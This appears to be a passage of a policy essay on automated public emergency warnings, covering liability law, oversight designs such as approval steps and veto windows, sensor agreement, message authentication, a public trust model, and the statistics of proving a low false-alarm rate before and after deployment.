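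The discretionary function exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't protect the government from lawsuits when its employees violate a specific, mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* in 1988. An agency would probably be protected if it were sued over its choice of a flood threshold, but less so if its staff skipped a sensor inspection that its own rules required. This gives agencies a reason to keep their duties vague, although clear duties improve oversight.

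State and local immunity varies, but many states protect officials' emergency decisions unless the officials were grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. Federal law also protects phone companies from claims over alerts they transmit or fail to transmit, as long as they meet their obligations under the alert program. That protection doesn't cover a company that sells warning software to a county, so the company's liability would depend on state law and its contract.

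The EU's new product liability rules will make software companies easier to sue. They treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules probably wouldn't cover a system that a public agency built for its own use, because nobody supplied it commercially.

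Officials can also face criminal charges. In 2012 an Italian court convicted seven experts and officials of manslaughter because of reassuring statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Higher courts later cleared six of them and upheld a reduced sentence for the seventh, a senior civil protection official.

Courts don't appear to have ruled on a public warning that an AI issued without human approval. A claim would probably be against whoever authorized the system or failed to maintain it. Those people should know beforehand that they are responsible, which is a good reason to require a signature like the one OMB demands.

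### Seven forms of oversight

An authority can combine most of the designs below. The times are approximate, and the last column gives a case that the design would probably have changed.

| Design | How it works | Time it adds | Case it would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each warning | A named person agrees to release it | About 5 minutes, or 90 if nobody answers | Ontario, 2020: one officer could send an alert alone |
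| Veto window | It goes out after a countdown unless someone stops it | The countdown, perhaps 2 minutes | Kerr County, 2025: a requested alert waited for a supervisor |
| Release rules approved in advance | It goes out when conditions set for that hazard occur | Almost none | Valencia, 2024: officials debated after learning the flow |
| Agreement between independent sources | Separate instruments must detect the danger | Seconds to minutes | Nevada, 2025: faulty readings shared a cause |
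| Fixed templates with limits | Software fills in vetted text, within a maximum area and number of alerts | Almost none | Los Angeles County, 2025: an alert lost its boundary |
| Automatic correction | Software sends a prepared follow-up when the evidence changes | None before release | Hawaii, 2018: the correction took 38 minutes |
| Authentication of senders | Equipment accepts only verified users and signed messages | Little online, but about 8.6 seconds for each older broadcast relay | Hijacked radio stations, 2025 |

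### Approvals and vetoes

Requiring human approval fails when nobody answers at night, but this is more of a problem for small county offices than for the National Weather Service. A state or national desk could approve draft warnings for hundreds of counties. It would need the local data and clear authority to act. Without them, it would still have to call a county official who may be asleep.

With a veto window, no one has to be woken to approve a warning. In the earlier flash flood example, a five-minute approval step had to stop about 45 percent of false alarms to do more good than harm. A two-minute countdown would have to stop about 32 percent. This assumes that the reviewer still wrongly stops 3 percent of true warnings and that the benefit of warning falls steadily over the first five minutes.

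Two minutes is long enough for staff to notice that a technician is working on the gauge or that a drill is under way, though critics could reasonably say it is too short to investigate anything. A greater danger is that staff will stop checking the drafts because the message goes out anyway. The software should record whether anyone opened each draft. If nobody usually does, the system is fully automatic in practice and should have to meet the same standard of proof as other fully automatic systems.

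### Rules that officials approve in advance

A release rule might require the software to send a certain template to certain streets when the creek passes three meters and is still rising. Officials would settle the legal questions and choose the protective action before the rain began. In Valencia, software following such a rule could have sent the alert as soon as the authorities had the flow reading.

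No committee can foresee every emergency. A rule written in spring could send people to a shelter that burned down in August. Each rule should have an owner, an expiry date, and a list of facts that must still be true, such as that the shelter is open. If the software can't confirm one of these facts, it should page someone and use simpler wording that doesn't depend on that fact, such as "walk uphill."

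This design works less well with a learned detector, which outputs a score instead of a water level. Officials can't judge whether a score of 0.8 is high enough for a warning unless past cases show how often such scores were right. They would have to approve that evidence along with the threshold.

### Agreement between sources

Requiring two sources to agree prevents many false alarms but also causes the system to miss more real events. Suppose each of two detectors catches 95 percent of real floods, and their failures are independent. Both will detect only about 90 percent of floods, so requiring agreement nearly doubles the share missed, from 5 to about 10 percent. If the system instead has three such detectors and requires any two to agree, it catches more than 99 percent, and one broken detector still can't trigger a warning alone.

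The calculation is wrong if the detectors share a weakness, such as the data link in Nevada, so engineers would also have to check each detector's power supply and software. Many streams have only one gauge or none. For those streams, the software could page a person immediately and issue the warning itself only if nobody vetoes it within a set time.

### Limits and corrections

A limit on the area a warning can cover can stop a local warning from reaching millions of people. In Los Angeles, the boundary vanished after staff had drawn it, so a limit inside the county's software might not have helped. IPAWS or the phone companies would have to enforce the limit. For example, if a sender had permission to warn only a few neighborhoods automatically, they could hold any alert it sent without a boundary.

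A limit on how often alerts are sent would help in cases like the repeated storm alerts in Manitoba. ATIS (2025), a telecommunications standards body, told the FCC that the way authorities use phone alerts most influences public confidence and whether people keep the alerts switched on. But an authority can't count alerts accurately if the network duplicates them. The FCC (2026) found that one carrier gives an alert a different identification number on each generation of its network, so a phone that moves between them may show the alert twice. It has proposed that each alert keep the same number on every network.

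A limit on the area that software may alert could block a warning during the worst disasters, when the danger spreads beyond that area. The software shouldn't discard such a warning. It could alert the approved area at once and ask a person whether to alert the rest.

Automatic correction carries a different risk, because the fault that caused a false warning could also cause a false all-clear. I would have the software stop repeating the alert and send a prepared message saying that officials are checking it and that people should stay somewhere safe. A person would then decide whether to tell them to go home. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to such an interim message, so an authority should do so before using one.

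Stopping repeats matters because some carriers send an alert more than once. In 2021 filings that the FCC cites, AT&T described repeating alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon repeated them once after a minute. The FCC now wants carriers to keep alerting people who enter the danger area until the emergency ends. That would help during a real fire, but a false alarm would also keep reaching new people until somebody canceled it.

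### Authentication

Officials can't veto a warning that bypasses their office. In 2025, attackers took over radio stations through poorly secured equipment and broadcast alert tones along with an offensive song. Strong passwords and firewalls make such break-ins harder, while digital signatures let equipment check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since.

IPAWS already digitally signs its alerts, but broadcasters may still transmit unsigned internet alerts from other systems. The FCC has proposed to end this. In a nationwide test in 2023, only 23 of 20,682 participants reported problems with signatures, which suggests that the change would rarely block a true alert.

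Older broadcast alerts travel as coded sound, which carries data slowly, so adding a digital signature would take about 8.6 seconds. Each station that relayed the alert might add as much again. Three relays could add almost 26 seconds, which is longer than the warning many people get before an earthquake. Signatures also depend on certificates that typically expire after a year, so a station that had lost its internet connection might reject a genuine warning. Authorities could accept the delay for floods and keep a faster route for earthquakes.

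A digital signature proves who sent a warning but doesn't prove that the warning is true. Hawaii's false missile alert, for example, came from a real authority. An automatic system also gives attackers a new target in its sensors. An attacker who fed false readings to a trusted sensor could produce a correctly signed false warning without stealing any password. The system would also need to authenticate its sensors, but a technician with access could still falsify a reading.

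### A trust model for phone alerts

Woody and Ellison worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Their team reviewed earlier research, interviewed experts, and surveyed the public and the officials who send alerts. They then built two Bayesian networks, one for each group. These statistical models link factors by probability, so a change in one factor alters the expected level of trust. The team simulated many combinations of factors to see which mattered most.

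In the model for the public, a person reads or hears an alert, understands it, believes it and then acts on it. People were more likely to act when the alert was spelled correctly, gave a clear instruction and a reason for it, used their main language and gave them more lead time. In the surveys, people responded much better to an order to stay indoors when it added "to avoid chemical exposure."

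Suppose 90 percent of people pass each of the four steps, so that about 66 percent act. If false alarms from a machine cut the share who believe the alert to 80 percent, about 58 percent will act. A faster warning could still save more lives, but only if the extra minutes helped that 58 percent enough to make up for the people who no longer act.

Woody and Ellison found that people are more likely to trust an alert when they can confirm it elsewhere. This could mislead people when the warning is automatic, because television, radio and social media may all repeat the same machine's mistake. A television station repeated such a mistake after the false earthquake alert in Nevada. Broadcasters could help by naming the source of an alert and telling viewers whether anyone had confirmed it.

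The officials' model covers whether phone alerts suit the emergency, are available when needed, and work. Officials became less willing to use the system as its reliability fell from 99.9 percent to 99 and then to 90 percent. An office that sends 40 alerts a year would expect one failure every 25 years at 99.9 percent reliability, one every two and a half years at 99 percent, and four a year at 90 percent.

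The project took place soon after phone alerts began in 2012, when few people had much experience with them, and it relied heavily on what people said in surveys. It also didn't measure how much trust people would lose if an AI made a mistake. The model is more useful for identifying which steps to monitor than for predicting how many people will obey a machine. The project advised that officials should be able to decide on, approve and send a message as quickly as the emergency requires, which still seems right.

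### How long a clean record has to be

An authority can test a system before letting it warn the public. During the trial, the software records when it would have sent an alert, and staff compare its decisions with what happened. Whenever it detects a danger, it should page the official on duty, who can still warn people. It should record its own decision before paging, so that the official's choice can't influence the result. The trial would also record how quickly and accurately officials respond, which most authorities don't track.

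Suppose a system produces false alarms independently, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T system-years (the number of systems multiplied by the years each one runs) is e^(−rT). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ T

A system that runs for one year without a false alarm could still have a rate as high as three false alarms a year. To show that a system produces fewer than one every ten years, the authority needs 30 system-years without a false alarm. If one occurs during the trial, the trial must be longer.

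| False alarms in the trial | 95% upper limit per year | System-years needed to show fewer than one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ T | 30 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ T | 47 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ T | 63 |

Good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true rate of one false alarm every 20 years, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30 system-years without one. The authority should decide before the trial how many false alarms it will allow and how long the trial will last. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop when the results happen to look good.

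Missed events need a separate test. A detector would have to catch 29 floods in a row to show that it misses fewer than 10 percent of them. If each creek floods once in ten years, 30 creeks provide about three floods a year, so the test would take nearly a decade. Using recorded floods can shorten the test, provided that engineers didn't train the detector on them.

The same reasoning applies to the reliability figures in the trust model. Showing that at least 99 percent of messages go through takes about 300 messages without a failure, and showing 99.9 percent takes about 3,000. An authority that sends only its monthly practice message would need 25 years to send 300.

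A silent trial also can't test delivery, because nothing reaches the public, so it wouldn't have revealed the missing boundary in Los Angeles. Authorities would have to send practice messages through the real software and networks to find such faults.

### Why thirty counties are not thirty tests

An authority in a hurry might run one model in 30 counties for a year and claim 30 system-years without a failure. That count is reasonable for faults that strike one county at a time, such as a blocked gauge, but not for a bad software update or a broken national data feed, which could affect every county at once.

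If such a shared fault occurs on average once every two years and triggers a false alarm in all 30 counties, a one-year trial has about a 61 percent chance of missing it. The authority would then record 30 county-years without a false alarm and conclude that each county should expect fewer than one in ten years. Each county would actually get about five in that time, and they would occur in all 30 counties at once.

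For shared faults, the trial provides only one year of evidence, however many counties take part. Waiting 30 years isn't realistic, so engineers have to look for these faults deliberately. They can cut a data link, freeze a feed or make several gauges report the same wrong reading, then check whether the software withholds a public warning and pages someone. They can also introduce each update in a few counties first. These tests can't prove that no other shared fault exists.

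### After the system goes live

A public log should show every warning the machine sent and every draft a person stopped. It should also list missed events, which are harder to record because the machine can't identify them itself. Someone has to compare the log with emergency calls, damage reports and hospital records. Digital Alert Systems proposes detailed records for FEMA and the FCC to inspect. Publishing most of these records would let researchers check the error rate too, though an authority might have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

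OMB allows the independent reviewer to work for the same agency if they took no part in developing the system. That is better than self-assessment, but the reviewer may still be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. A body like the one that investigates air crashes would be more convincing. It could also collect reports of failures from hundreds of counties, few of which would see enough failures on their own to notice a pattern.

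If the supplier updates the detector every six months, accumulating 30 system-years on one version would require 60 separate systems. OMB sensibly defines a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The authority could rerun its recorded cases after every change, even to one line of a prompt, and require a new silent trial when the detector or threshold changes. The contract should also prohibit the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

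Suppliers will object that this delays improvements that could save lives. The objection is valid if the old version is missing real floods. The authority could run the new version alongside the old one and let it page officials from the first day, while the old version keeps its permission to warn the public.

The authority also needs to decide in advance when to suspend automatic release. If it accepts one false alarm per county every ten years, it should expect about three a year across 30 counties. A rule that suspended the system after seven false alarms in a year would suspend an acceptable system in about 3 percent of years. If the true rate were three times the accepted rate, the rule would suspend the system in about 79 percent of years. These percentages assume that false alarms are independent, so the authority needs a second rule for shared faults, such as stopping releases when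 several counties that don't share a storm issue alerts within minutes of each other.

Suspending the whole system might leave a town with no warning if a real flood came the following week. The authority could instead suspend only the machine's permission to send warnings and leave the detector running. The detector would page an official, who would have to approve each warning until engineers had fixed the fault. This would require enough staff to answer at night, and they would need regular practice at a job the machine normally does.
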